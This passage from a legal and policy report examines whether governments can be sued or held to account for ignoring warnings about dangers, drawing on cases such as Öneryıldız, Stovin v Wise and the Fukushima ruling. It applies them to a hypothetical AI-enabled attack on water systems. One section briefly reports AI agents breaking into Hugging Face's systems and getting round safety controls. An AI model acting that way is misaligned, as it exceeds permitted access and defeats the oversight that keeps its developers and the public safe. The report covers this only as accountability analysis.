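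A serious danger doesn't by itself lift the presumption. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes how an appeals court later applied it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action. The judges found no standard in the nuclear statute or the commission's own regulations for judging the refusal.

Congress can lift the presumption against review by telling an agency when to act. The justices cited a law on union elections, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a complaint and "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act provides only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend a dangerous model, so a court would probably refuse to review a decision not to suspend one. A court might be able to enforce the bill's duty to review developers' reports.

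A court may be unable to enforce a duty even when the statute says "shall". In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group complained that a federal agency was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that the law required it to keep fit for wilderness. The justices held that a court can order only a discrete action that the law requires. They refused to intervene because this law set the goal but let the agency choose the means. A statute that required a minister to "protect the public from dangerous AI" would have the same weakness, but a duty to reply to a letter by 9 April would not, because it specifies the action.

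Three years later, in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let states and campaigners demand better reasons for an agency's refusal to regulate. Campaigners had asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, partly because the president preferred voluntary programmes and because regulation might weaken America's position in negotiations with other countries. *Heckler* had not settled whether courts can review refusals to make rules, and five of the nine justices now held that they can, though only lightly. Under the statute, the question was whether the gases endangered the public, and the agency's reasons didn't address it. The justices told the agency to base its reasons on the statute but didn't order it to regulate. In December 2009 the agency found that the gases were dangerous.

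Governments defend their inaction on AI much as the EPA defended its inaction on greenhouse gases, by pointing to voluntary schemes and foreign competitors. Those reasons might well fail in court if an AI statute required an official to decide whether a model endangered the public. But no federal AI statute requires this, and the EPA issued its greenhouse gas finding ten years after the petition.

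Marshall pointed out an easier way to get an explanation. Under American administrative law, an agency that denies a written request made in connection with its proceedings generally has to briefly explain why. Somebody who knew of a warning could therefore write to the responsible agency and ask it to act. If the agency refused, an official would have to write an explanation, though it might be only two sentences long.

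### Orders to act in England and the European Union

English judges don't presume that a government's inaction is beyond review. They ask whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether the minister was right. Acting lawfully includes considering the obviously relevant facts and not being irrational.

The classic case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the prices the national milk marketing board paid them. The agriculture minister could refer such complaints to a committee but declined, partly because he would then be expected to act on its recommendations. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ordered him to consider the complaint properly. He referred it to the committee, which agreed with the farmers, but he rejected its advice.

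Courts go further when the law sets a numerical limit. Britain was breaking legal limits on nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic, and in April 2015 the Supreme Court ordered ministers to produce a new plan by the end of that year. The High Court later found two successive plans inadequate. The judges did not have to decide how much pollution was too much, because the law had already set the limits. A legal threshold for dangerous AI models would help judges in the same way.

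The closest English case to an ignored warning is *Gardner*, which the High Court decided in April 2022. Two women whose fathers died in care homes challenged the government's policy, in March 2020, of quickly moving hospital patients into care homes during the Covid-19 pandemic. The court ruled the policy unlawful because ministers had not properly considered the risk that people without symptoms could infect residents, although scientists had already raised that risk. The ruling was a formal public censure, but it came two years after the deaths, and the court rejected the families' human rights claims.

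In the water-system case, suppose the March letter leaks in May. The Water Industry Act 1991 lets ministers give water companies directions in the interests of national security or to reduce the effects of an emergency. A town's residents could argue that no rational minister would ignore such a letter when deciding whether to use that power, and a court could hear the case urgently before September. The court might order the minister to consider the warning. It couldn't order a halt to the model's sales, because no law gave the minister the power to stop them. The case would end once the minister had read the letter and recorded a rational decision to do nothing.

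Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states and other EU institutions take the Commission to court for failing to act. They must first call on it to act. If the Commission hasn't stated its position within two months, they have two more months to sue. Private parties can also sue, but only over a decision that the Commission should have addressed to them.

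In 2015, Sweden won a case against the European Commission for failing to act. An EU law had given the Commission until December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline because it wanted to study the economic effects first, and the EU's General Court ruled that it had broken the law. The Commission adopted the first criteria in 2017.

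Article 265 is much weaker without a deadline like Sweden's. The complainant has to show that the Commission was obliged to act, but the AI Act lets the Commission choose whether to use its powers over a dangerous model. The Commission can also end the case by stating its position, even if it refuses to act. A member state could still use the procedure to press the Commission to answer an alert from the scientific panel within two months.

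### Compensation in the United States

Americans can sue the federal government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but not over its "discretionary functions". The Supreme Court explained the exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old, had caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first getting test data that the rules required.

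The justices set out two steps. A court first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy required the official to take a specific action. If it did, the official had no discretion, and the exception doesn't apply. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. If so, the government is immune, even if the official chose badly. The Berkovitz family could continue their case because an official has no discretion to skip a required check.

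*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second step harder for victims. Thomas Gaubert, the largest shareholder of a failed Texas savings bank, sued for $100 million over regulators' involvement in running it. The justices held that when officials have discretion, courts should presume that they used it on policy grounds. The test is whether the decision was open to policy analysis, regardless of what the official was thinking.

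An official who threw a warning letter away therefore gets the same protection as one who studied it for a month and decided the risk was worth taking. The exception exists to stop judges from second-guessing policy, but it also protects officials who never made a policy decision.

The litigation after Hurricane Katrina shows how much the exception covers. The Army Corps of Engineers dug a shipping channel near New Orleans and for years put off protecting its banks with rock. The banks eroded until the channel was about three times its planned width, which exposed a nearby levee to larger waves, and the levee failed in 2005. A federal judge found the Corps negligent in 2009 and awarded several victims about $720,000. Three appeal judges upheld the decision in March 2012, then reversed it that September. They concluded that the Corps could have had policy reasons for the delay, even though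 it seems mostly to have misjudged the engineering.

Landowners then claimed instead that the flooding amounted to the government taking their property. They won at first but lost on appeal in 2018. The judges held that the government doesn't take property by failing to act, and that the landowners hadn't properly shown what would have happened without the government's involvement, including its construction of levees.

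### Compensation in English law

In English law, a stranger who sees a child drowning generally has no legal duty to help, and the courts treat public authorities in much the same way. An authority can be liable for causing harm but usually isn't liable for failing to prevent it, unless the authority created the danger, made it worse or took on responsibility for the victim.

*Stovin v Wise* (1996) is close to the water-system case. A county council knew that a bank of earth blocked drivers' view at a dangerous junction. It had the power to get the bank removed and had agreed to pay for the work. It wrote to the landowner, got no reply and did nothing more. Eleven months later, a car pulling out of the junction hit a motorcyclist. The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the council didn't have to compensate him. Lord Hoffmann, for the majority, wrote that a public authority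 could be liable for not using a power only if its failure to do so was irrational and there were exceptional grounds for thinking that Parliament meant victims to be compensated.

The Supreme Court also rejected a negligence claim in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015). Joanna Michael had phoned the police to report that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back. The police gave the call a lower priority than it deserved, and he killed her. The majority held that the police owed her no duty in negligence, because making them liable for failing to protect people from criminals would impose a duty that private citizens don't have. But the court allowed her family to take a claim to trial under the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts.

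### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. The leading case on warnings under Article 2 is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), decided by the European Court of Human Rights.

From the early 1970s, four districts of Istanbul dumped their household rubbish on a hillside at Ümraniye. Nobody lived nearby at first, but a slum gradually spread to within about 50 metres of the tip. In 1988 Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house there, without permission, for himself and twelve relatives. The authorities charged residents council tax and supplied some of them with water and electricity.

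In April 1991 the district council of Ümraniye asked a local court to appoint experts to inspect the tip. In their report, dated 7 May, the experts listed many dangers. Rotting rubbish produces methane, which can explode when mixed with air, and the tip had no system for collecting it. The experts wrote "May God preserve us" because so many homes were close by.

The warning reached the right people quickly. The four councils that used the rubbish tip received it on 27 May, the provincial governor on 7 June, and the Prime Minister's Environment Office on 18 June. The Environment Office urged the city and the district to fix the problems and report back.

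Istanbul City Council and two of the districts responded by asking the court to set the report aside, arguing that the experts had written it without their knowledge. They filed no further arguments. In August 1992 Ümraniye's mayor asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city council opposed him, partly because his own council had done nothing to clean it up. The city planned to replace the tip with modern sites during 1993, and Ümraniye announced that it would allow no more dumping from 15 May that year.

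The methane exploded on 28 April 1993, 17 days before that date. The mountain of rubbish slid onto the houses below and killed 39 people, including nine close relatives of Öneryıldız.

Within three weeks, a panel of engineers had assigned a quarter of the blame each to the city council, the district council and the residents, and an eighth each to the environment ministry and the national government. A Turkish court eventually convicted the mayors of Istanbul and Ümraniye of neglecting their duties and gave them suspended fines worth about €9.70. Another court ordered the authorities to pay Öneryıldız and his surviving children about €2,300, which they still hadn't received by 2004.

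The judges in Strasbourg, where the European court sits, found that Turkey had violated the right to life, first by failing to protect the residents and then by failing to respond properly to their deaths. They applied a test with three main parts:

1. The authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to people's lives.
2. They failed to take the preventive measures that were necessary and sufficient to protect those people.
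3. Taking those measures would not have placed an impossible or disproportionate burden on them.

The judges thought that several authorities knew of the danger by 27 May 1991 at the latest. They said a gas-extraction system "could have been an effective measure" and would not have cost too much. They did not accept the government's argument that the residents had chosen to live there illegally, because the state had tolerated the slum and taxed it. They also rejected the challenge to the validity of the experts' report, and suspected the councils of stalling.

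Because Öneryıldız's claim was against Turkey, he didn't have to prove which official had failed. That matters when many people share responsibility, as they did here, where the engineers divided it into eighths. But a finding against the whole country puts little pressure on any one official, which is probably why the judges also criticized the fines.

### The mudslides at Tyrnauz

Turkish authorities had set up the tip themselves, whereas private companies build frontier AI. The European Court of Human Rights addressed part of this difference in *Budayeva and Others v Russia* (2008), a case about a town in the Caucasus where mudslides happen most summers. The court confirmed that the duty to protect life covers any activity, "whether public or not", that may endanger life.

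The warnings in that case were unusually clear. A mudslide in 1999 had damaged the dam that protected the town of Tyrnauz. That August, the institute that monitored mudslides told the regional disaster minister that the dam needed repair and the town needed a warning system. In January 2000 it wrote to the region's prime minister that observation posts in the mountains were essential even if the dam couldn't be repaired. In March the head of the district warned the prime minister of possible record losses and casualties. On 7 July the institute asked again for the posts. Eleven days later the first mudslide hit, and eight people died. The regional government had set aside no money for repairs, and no observation posts were in place.

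The judges held Russia responsible for the death of Vladimir Budayev and for injuries to others. They stressed that the government gave no reason for failing to set up the posts. They also criticised Russian courts for making victims prove how much damage official negligence had caused, even though only the authorities had the necessary information.

But the judges limited this duty. They gave states more leeway over natural disasters than over dangerous human activities, and more over property than over lives. The residents got no further compensation for their ruined flats. The mudslide had been exceptionally strong, so it was unclear how much a repaired dam would have reduced the damage. A warning system could have helped people evacuate but would not have protected the buildings.

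AI is a human activity, which favours victims. But an attack on water systems would also be a crime, and the test for protecting people from criminals usually requires a known threat to identifiable people. The court has been willing to relax this requirement. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), about the 2004 Beslan school siege, it found a violation because the authorities had known for days that terrorists were planning to attack a school in the area at the start of term, and had done little to protect any school there. That warning was far more specific about time and place than a warning of a 2% chance of an attack somewhere in Britain within a year.

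### Fukushima and the problem of causation

Victims also have to show that the government's inaction made a difference. Thousands of people failed to show this after the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, although they had a fairly strong case that the state had been too slow.

In July 2002 a Japanese government committee published a long-term assessment that put the chance of a large earthquake off the country's Pacific coast, with a tsunami magnitude of around 8.2, at about 20% within 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had a study done using this assessment. In the study's worst case, a tsunami would reach 15.7 metres above sea level south-east of the reactors, which stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and flood the area near the buildings up to 2.6 metres deep. TEPCO looked at possible defences, then asked an engineering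 society for more research. The industry minister could have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant but didn't.

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.1. It came from the east as well as the south-east, flooded the site to a depth of 5.5 metres, and knocked out the emergency power.

Evacuees sued TEPCO and the state in about 30 cases. In 2020 the Sendai High Court ruled that the minister should have acted by the end of 2006. The judges presumed that precautions would have worked, since the state had offered no good evidence that they would have failed. The Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022) overturned this ruling by three votes to one. Under Japanese law, a minister's failure to use a power is illegal if it is "extremely unreasonable", and the state has to pay only if using the power would have prevented the damage. The majority found that the minister would probably have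 ordered a seawall designed for the tsunami in TEPCO's study, because that was how Japan protected its nuclear plants at the time. Such a wall would mostly have guarded the south-east side, and the real tsunami would probably have flooded the plant anyway.

The choice of a seawall as the precaution matters because the plant might have survived even a wave that nobody had predicted if the minister had ordered watertight doors or had the emergency generators moved uphill. Mamoru Miura, who dissented, thought the precautions should have included watertight protection. Hiroyuki Kanno, in the majority, replied that no expert had seriously argued for it before the accident, and that judges shouldn't blame officials for not knowing what only the accident revealed. Still, he found it hard not to feel that TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow".

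Another judge in the majority, Koichi Kusano, suggested asking instead whether the accident would have happened if the tsunami had been only as large as the one in the warning. If so, he thought, there was a case for holding the state liable, because the danger it had ignored was serious enough to cause the disaster. He went through the plant reactor by reactor, decided that the smaller wave would probably not have caused a similar accident, and voted for the state. Under his test, liability depends more on whether officials ignored a warning that mattered and less on the size of the wave that happened to arrive.

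The majority found only that using regulatory powers would probably not have prevented the accident. They did not decide whether the minister's failure to use them had been illegal, and a campaign group criticised them for this in CNIC's *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*. According to JAIF, a nuclear industry body, the government's chief spokesman nevertheless said on the day of the ruling that he took it to mean that not using the powers "is not illegal".

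TEPCO still has to pay, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable whether or not they were negligent. It owed slightly over ¥1.4 billion in the first four cases (The Japan Times, 2022). Lower courts have followed the ruling on the state. On 2 September, a court in Osaka cleared the state and ordered TEPCO to pay 103 people about ¥90 million in total (Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026)). In August, 176 evacuees had dropped their claims against the government when they settled with the company (Jiji Press' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO* (2026)).

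### The water-system case under each system

Suppose the September attack also kills several people, including hospital patients, and their families sue. To compare legal systems, suppose too that the same events happen in each country and that the minister had the power to suspend the model.

Proving knowledge is easy, because the letter has a date and the minister's name on it. European human rights law also covers what officials ought to have known, so leaving the letter unopened would not be a defence. A claimant doesn't usually have to show that officials could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child might get burned, even though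 the explosion was not foreseeable. Similarly, it shouldn't matter if the attackers broke into a different make of pump controller from the one in AISI's test.

The families would find it much harder to show that the minister owed them anything. In the United States their case would probably fail on this point, because the minister had a choice and the choice was open to policy analysis. An English negligence claim would probably fail too, unless the minister had made matters worse, perhaps by assuring water companies that the model was safe.

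Under Article 2, the main dispute would be whether the risk was "real and immediate". British judges have accepted fairly low probabilities. In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), a hospital let a suicidal patient go home for the weekend. Experts put her risk of suicide at 5%, rising to 20% over the next two days, and the Supreme Court found that this was enough. A 2% chance in a year is much lower, and the people in danger could be anywhere in the country. But an attack could kill many people at once, and the danger lasted as long as the model stayed on sale. A court could reasonably decide either way.

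If the families won on that point, they would have a strong argument that the minister had breached the duty. Ordering water companies to check their systems is cheap, and this minister considered no measures. A minister who had written down reasons for waiting would have a much stronger defense, at least in Europe.

Whether the families can prove causation depends on which measures the court considers. The earlier calculation assumed that suspending sales would avert half the expected damage. If that means a 50% chance of preventing the attack, the families would narrowly fail the English negligence test, which requires more than 50%. Suppose that checks on the water companies' systems would have had a 40% chance of stopping the attack, independently of the suspension. The chance of both measures failing would then be 30% (0.5 × 0.6), so together they would have had a 70% chance of success.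 The families would therefore want to argue that a reasonable minister would have taken both steps, while the government would want to discuss only one, as with the seawall at Fukushima. The European court has a less demanding test, which is whether reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome, and a 40% chance probably qualifies.

| Legal system | Duty | Knowledge | Breach | Causation |
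|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Federal Tort Claims Act | Claim barred, because the minister had a policy choice | Makes no difference | Court doesn't reach it | Court doesn't reach it |
| England, negligence | Probably none | Shown by the letter, but not enough to create a duty | Court doesn't reach it | More likely than not |
| European human rights law | Yes, if a 2% yearly risk is "real and immediate" | Shown by the letter | Strong case, since the minister considered nothing | A real prospect of a different outcome |
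| Japan, State Redress Act | Arises from the minister's power to act | Shown by the letter | Inaction must be "extremely unreasonable" | Action would have prevented the harm |

People who lost only money or their water supply would have weaker claims. *Budayeva* gives governments more leeway in protecting property than in protecting life, so a shop owner who had to close for a week would have little chance of winning a case against the minister in any of these systems.

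### Lawsuits over AI so far

No claim that a government ignored a warning about frontier AI seems to have reached a court by early December 2026. Most AI safety cases are against companies. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes suits by families who blame chatbots for suicides and delusions. A British claim over sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok is against Grok's developer, xAI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

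When governments are sued in AI cases, the complaint is usually about an action rather than a failure to act. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* covers challenges to disclosure laws and to the Pentagon's treatment of an AI company as a security risk. In April, campaigners threatened to sue Britain's technology secretary over the use of AI to process consultation responses (MLex, *UK tech minister could face challenge over AI use*, 2026). Governments sometimes bring the case themselves. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

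This pattern fits the law. A family can sue a company for negligence without finding a statute that required anyone to act, and it knows which product it is suing over. To sue a government over a warning, the family would first have to learn that the warning existed. AISI's November letter is public, which removes that obstacle for at least one warning, but the letter describes a general danger and hasn't yet been followed by the kind of harm that leads to a claim.

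### Whether state liability improves decisions

Making the state pay damages could improve its decisions. In the water-system case, the minister's department has little money at stake. A department that expected to pay for damage it could have prevented would have a reason to read the warnings it receives. Lawsuits also make documents public. Much of what is known about the warnings at Tyrnauz comes from official letters that the victims submitted to the court.

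Damages under the Human Rights Act are unlikely to provide this incentive on their own. In *Rabone*, the parents received £5,000 each. If an attack killed 100 people and every family received £10,000, the total would be £1 million. At a 2% annual chance of an attack, the expected bill is £20,000 a year, less than the £100,000 that a proper answer to the warning might cost. The finding of a violation may worry a minister more than the damages.

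Even large awards may not influence officials much. The American law professor Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to votes rather than to profit and loss, so there is no reason to expect them to react to damages as a company would. The money comes from taxpayers, often under a later government. Joanna Schwartz, another law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that American police officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money that people won in civil rights cases against them. (The prosecution of individual officials raises different problems.)

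Liability could also make officials too cautious. If a department can lose a lawsuit for leaving a dangerous model on sale, but never for suspending a safe one, its lawyers will recommend suspension too often. In the earlier example, 98 of the 116 flagged models were safe, so suspending every flagged model would mostly remove safe ones from sale. Judges would also be ruling after an attack, when hindsight could distort their view of what officials should have done.

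The cases are weak evidence that liability improves decisions. The authorities covered the Ümraniye tip with earth and fitted air ducts before the final judgment in 2004. Russia set aside money to rebuild the defences at Tyrnauz in 2001, seven years before it lost in Strasbourg. Japan adopted stricter nuclear rules even though the state won in court. In all three places, the disaster, rather than damages, seems to have prompted the change. But the main benefit of liability would be to make officials prevent disasters for fear of being sued, and disasters that are prevented never become cases.

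Victims need compensation whether or not paying it changes anyone's behaviour. Compulsory insurance or strict liability for developers could provide it more reliably than a suit against a minister, as TEPCO's payments suggest. Courts would then matter more for judging what officials did, so judges should decide whether the inaction was lawful before they turn to causation. Japan's Supreme Court went straight to causation, so after some 30 lawsuits officials there still don't know whether the law allowed them to leave an earthquake warning unused for almost nine years.

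## Parliaments, inquiries and the personal liability of officials

MPs can question a minister without needing a victim, a statute or proof of causation, though their power to enforce is far more limited. In the water-system case, they could have asked the minister in April about the March letter, if any of them had known it existed.

### What MPs can do to a minister

Commons select committees, which usually each cover one department or subject, can "send for persons, papers and records". They can summon an official or a company director, but not a minister, because ministers sit in Parliament and only a whole House can order its own members to attend. By convention, ministers nearly always attend anyway, as Burnham did when he appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November.

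The House as a whole can also demand documents. In November 2018 MPs voted to see the government's full legal advice on its Brexit deal, but ministers published only a summary. On 4 December the House found ministers in contempt by 311 votes to 293, and they published the full advice the next day. That government had no majority of its own, whereas a minister whose party holds a large majority can usually expect to win such a vote.

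MPs can pass a motion censuring a minister, but it has no legal effect, and only the prime minister can dismiss the minister. MPs can also bring down the whole government with a vote of no confidence, but they are unlikely to do so over an unanswered letter.

The Commons punishes MPs most severely for lying to it. Under the Ministerial Code, a minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. In 2023 a committee said it would have recommended suspending Boris Johnson from the Commons for 90 days for misleading MPs about parties during the Covid lockdowns, had he not already given up his seat. A minister who lied about the March letter would therefore risk a heavier penalty than one who admitted never reading it.

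The US Congress can issue subpoenas and refer people who defy them to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. In 2012 the House of Representatives held Attorney General Eric Holder, the head of that department, in contempt for withholding documents, and the department declined to prosecute him.

### The committee letters of September 2026

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), put four questions about the incident:

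1. What did the government think it meant for Britain's AI safety framework?
2. What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and did Narayan think they were adequate?
3. What had the government discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from getting round safety controls, and how confident was it in their testing before release?
4. Were voluntary commitments still sufficient, or was the government considering new legal requirements?

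Another four questions were about Matt Clifford, who was taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it. None seems to have appeared by early December, though Narayan may have replied privately. Her second question was awkward for him because another committee found in November that Britain had no compulsory incident reporting for AI. In a comment relevant to her fourth question, he told Reuters that if regulation came to look useful, "of course, we will look at it", according to ITPro's *Reports*.

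Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan replied on 23 September. He confirmed that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, enclosed an article he had written for the *Times*, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He didn't commit to any action, mention Hugging Face or answer any of Onwurah's questions.

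The two-month convention for answering committee reports doesn't cover letters, whose only deadline is the one the chair sets. MPs have no set penalty for a minister who misses either deadline, so a chair whose letter goes unanswered can write again, complain in public or call a hearing.

Parliamentary committees can sometimes get witnesses to appear by persisting. Byrne's committee asked in July to meet AISI and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away at party conferences, according to a September letter of complaint published by UK Parliament. AISI's representatives gave evidence on 13 October, alongside senior officials. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said the officials had admitted that the government had "still not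 decided how or when it will act". The committee plans to keep the inquiry open and return to unanswered questions.

The Treasury Committee got a reply more easily. It wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI on 25 June. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026), which contains the reply, is dated 16 July, three weeks later. The committee published both letters on 2 September, seven weeks after the reply.

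All of these MPs asked about things they had already heard of. Onwurah could write about Hugging Face because the break-in had been in the news for weeks, but no journalist had reported the March letter.

### Public inquiries

After a disaster, ministers can set up a public inquiry, usually under a judge. The Inquiries Act 2005 lets the chair of a statutory inquiry compel witnesses and documents, and people who refuse can go to prison. Inquiries therefore often find emails that officials never expected to become public, as the Grenfell inquiry did.

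But an inquiry can only criticise people and recommend changes. As the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) point out, it can't decide whether anyone is liable in civil or criminal law, award damages or impose a penalty. A minister also chooses the chair and writes the terms of reference, so in the water-system case a colleague of the minister who ignored the letter might decide what the inquiry could investigate.

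Ministers launched 87 inquiries between 1990 and 2025, compared with 19 in the previous 30 years, and a record 25 were open at once, according to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Debate*.

Inquiries are slow and expensive. The National Audit Office found in 2018 that those set up since 2005 had taken 40 months on average. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 68 inquiries between 1990 and 2017, which cost at least £639 million, or about £9 million each. Large ones cost far more. The Covid inquiry had spent about £190 million by November 2025. That month, more than five years after the first lockdown, it published its findings on political decisions in the pandemic, concluding that governments had done "too little, too late".

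The same 68 inquiries made 2,791 recommendations. Parliamentary committees fully followed up only six of the inquiries to see whether the government had carried out the recommendations. Nobody checked most of the other recommendations, though governments may have carried out many of them.

If ministers set up an inquiry in the December after the water attack and it took the average time, its report would come out more than three years later, in April. The minister would probably have left the job by then. The report might help the next minister, and the families would learn about the letter, but the public would have learned of it sooner from the six-month audit suggested earlier.

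### Ministerial directions

Britain already has a procedure that requires ministers to take responsibility in writing for some decisions before any harm is done. The permanent secretary, a department's most senior civil servant, is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money. HM Treasury's *Accounting Officer Assessments Guidance* (2023) sets four standards for a spending proposal. It must be legal and within budget, meet high standards of public conduct, be good value for money, and be feasible.

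A permanent secretary who thinks a proposal fails one of these tests first tries to fix it. If that doesn't work, the official writes to the minister to explain the problem and ask for a formal instruction, called a ministerial direction. The minister can reply with an order to go ahead, giving reasons. The official must obey, but promptly sends both letters to the Public Accounts Committee and the head of the National Audit Office, and normally publishes them. If the subject is secret, the chairs of two Commons committees still get the letters, with an estimate of when the need for secrecy will end.

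When a minister issues a direction, the minister rather than the official becomes accountable for the spending (Institute for Government, 2021). Peter Riddell, then the institute's head, told Civil Service World that officials want a direction as "protection for them" when they face a committee.

In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran Britain's aid department, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia because it was poor value. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to pay. In 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. A ministerial direction doesn't make an unlawful payment legal, but this one made clear that the decision was Hurd's.

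Prospect's *No minister* counts 89 ministerial directions between 1990 and the end of 2020. There were normally two or three a year, but there were 19 in 2020, mostly because of the pandemic. Some large projects that failed had gone ahead without one, including an NHS computer programme that cost £10 billion. Asking for a direction may damage an official's career, but ministers rarely suffer for giving one. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* also found that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers.

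Publication isn't guaranteed either. One direction, about a lawsuit by a sacked adviser, took nine months to become public. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, and the Treasury minister James Murray replied in March that such information "is not published" (Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*).

#### A signed decision not to act

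A direction works because the minister wants something. The official won't release the money without a signature, so the minister has to sign. A minister who wants to do nothing about an AI warning needs no money and no signature, and gets their way by leaving the letter in a drawer. To copy the device, the government would have to make something happen automatically unless the minister signs. It could work like this:

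1. AISI sends each formal warning to the permanent secretary as well as the minister.
2. Within 14 days the permanent secretary writes down whether the minister's plan is a reasonable response to the risk. Having no plan counts as a plan to do nothing.
3. If the answer is no, the minister must either change the plan or sign a direction to take no further action, with reasons.
4. If the minister does neither within another seven days, officials take a cheap protective step that the government has agreed in advance, such as sending the warning to the companies at risk.
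5. The letters go to the relevant committee chairs and the National Audit Office the same day, and officials publish them once it is safe.

In the water-system case, the permanent secretary would have until 24 March to give a view. Since suspending sales would save an expected £100 million and cost £40 million, doing nothing would be hard to defend. The minister would have until 31 March to sign. If no one acted on the letter, the National Cyber Security Centre would write to the water companies on 1 April, and they would have five months to check their systems.

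The permanent secretary would have to write an assessment of every formal warning, so writing one would look less like defiance than asking for a direction does now. Officials would gain some power over an elected minister, but the minister could stop the protective step with a single signature.

The existing procedure rests largely on Treasury guidance, so Burnham could probably introduce most of this proposal without waiting for a bill, but a later prime minister could drop it just as easily.

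### The Hillsborough Law

Personal liability goes further than publicity because it threatens an official with prison. The main British proposal is named after the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield, which killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Police covered up their mistakes and blamed the fans. A jury acquitted the police commander of manslaughter in 2019, and the only person convicted over the disaster was the former secretary of the club that owned the stadium, who was fined £6,500 for a safety offence. In 2021 a judge stopped the trial of two retired officers and a police solicitor over altered witness statements. He ruled that the statements had gone to a public inquiry, which was not a court, so changing them could not pervert the course of justice.

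Burnham introduced the first version of the law as a backbencher, but it lapsed at the 2017 election. The Commons approved the present Public Office (Accountability) Bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after the government agreed to include the intelligence services (Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The Lords gave it a second reading on 1 September. The bill seems not to be law yet, since the latest text on UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* is dated 21 October and the campaign group JUSTICE's *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill* lists a December briefing for the Lords report stage.

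As it left the Commons, the bill contained four main offences:

| Offence | What prosecutors must show | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Failing in the duty of candour | The person withheld help from an inquiry or inquest in order to obstruct it or, once told to provide information, recklessly | 2 years |
| Misleading the public | Significant or repeated dishonesty about a serious matter, which did or could do harm | 2 years |
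| Seriously improper acts | The person used an office, or failed to use it, to gain a benefit or harm someone, and should have known this was seriously improper | 10 years |
| Breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury | The person intentionally or recklessly caused such harm, or a significant risk of it, and fell far below the expected standard | 14 years |

The last offence could cover ignored warnings, since it includes failures to act and does not require a death. It applies only if the office itself carries a duty to protect people from death or serious injury. The Ministry of Justice gives firefighters, police and service personnel as examples. A judge would decide whether the minister in the water-system case had such a duty, and would probably say no, because no law on AI gave the minister one. A statute that required the minister to act on AISI's warnings might change the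 answer.

Prosecutors could instead charge the minister with the offence of seriously improper acts, which covers an official who, to protect somebody's reputation, fails to use a power. They would need evidence that the minister delayed acting on the letter to avoid embarrassment, because a minister who never got round to reading it gained nothing from the delay.

The bill would put this minister at much greater legal risk after September. The minister could be imprisoned for two years for telling the public in October that nobody had warned the government, or for hiding the letter from an inquiry. These offences would close the gap that ended the 2021 trial. But they apply mostly to people who cover up a failure, so they are less likely to reach a minister who has little to hide because they asked for no advice in March and kept no notes.

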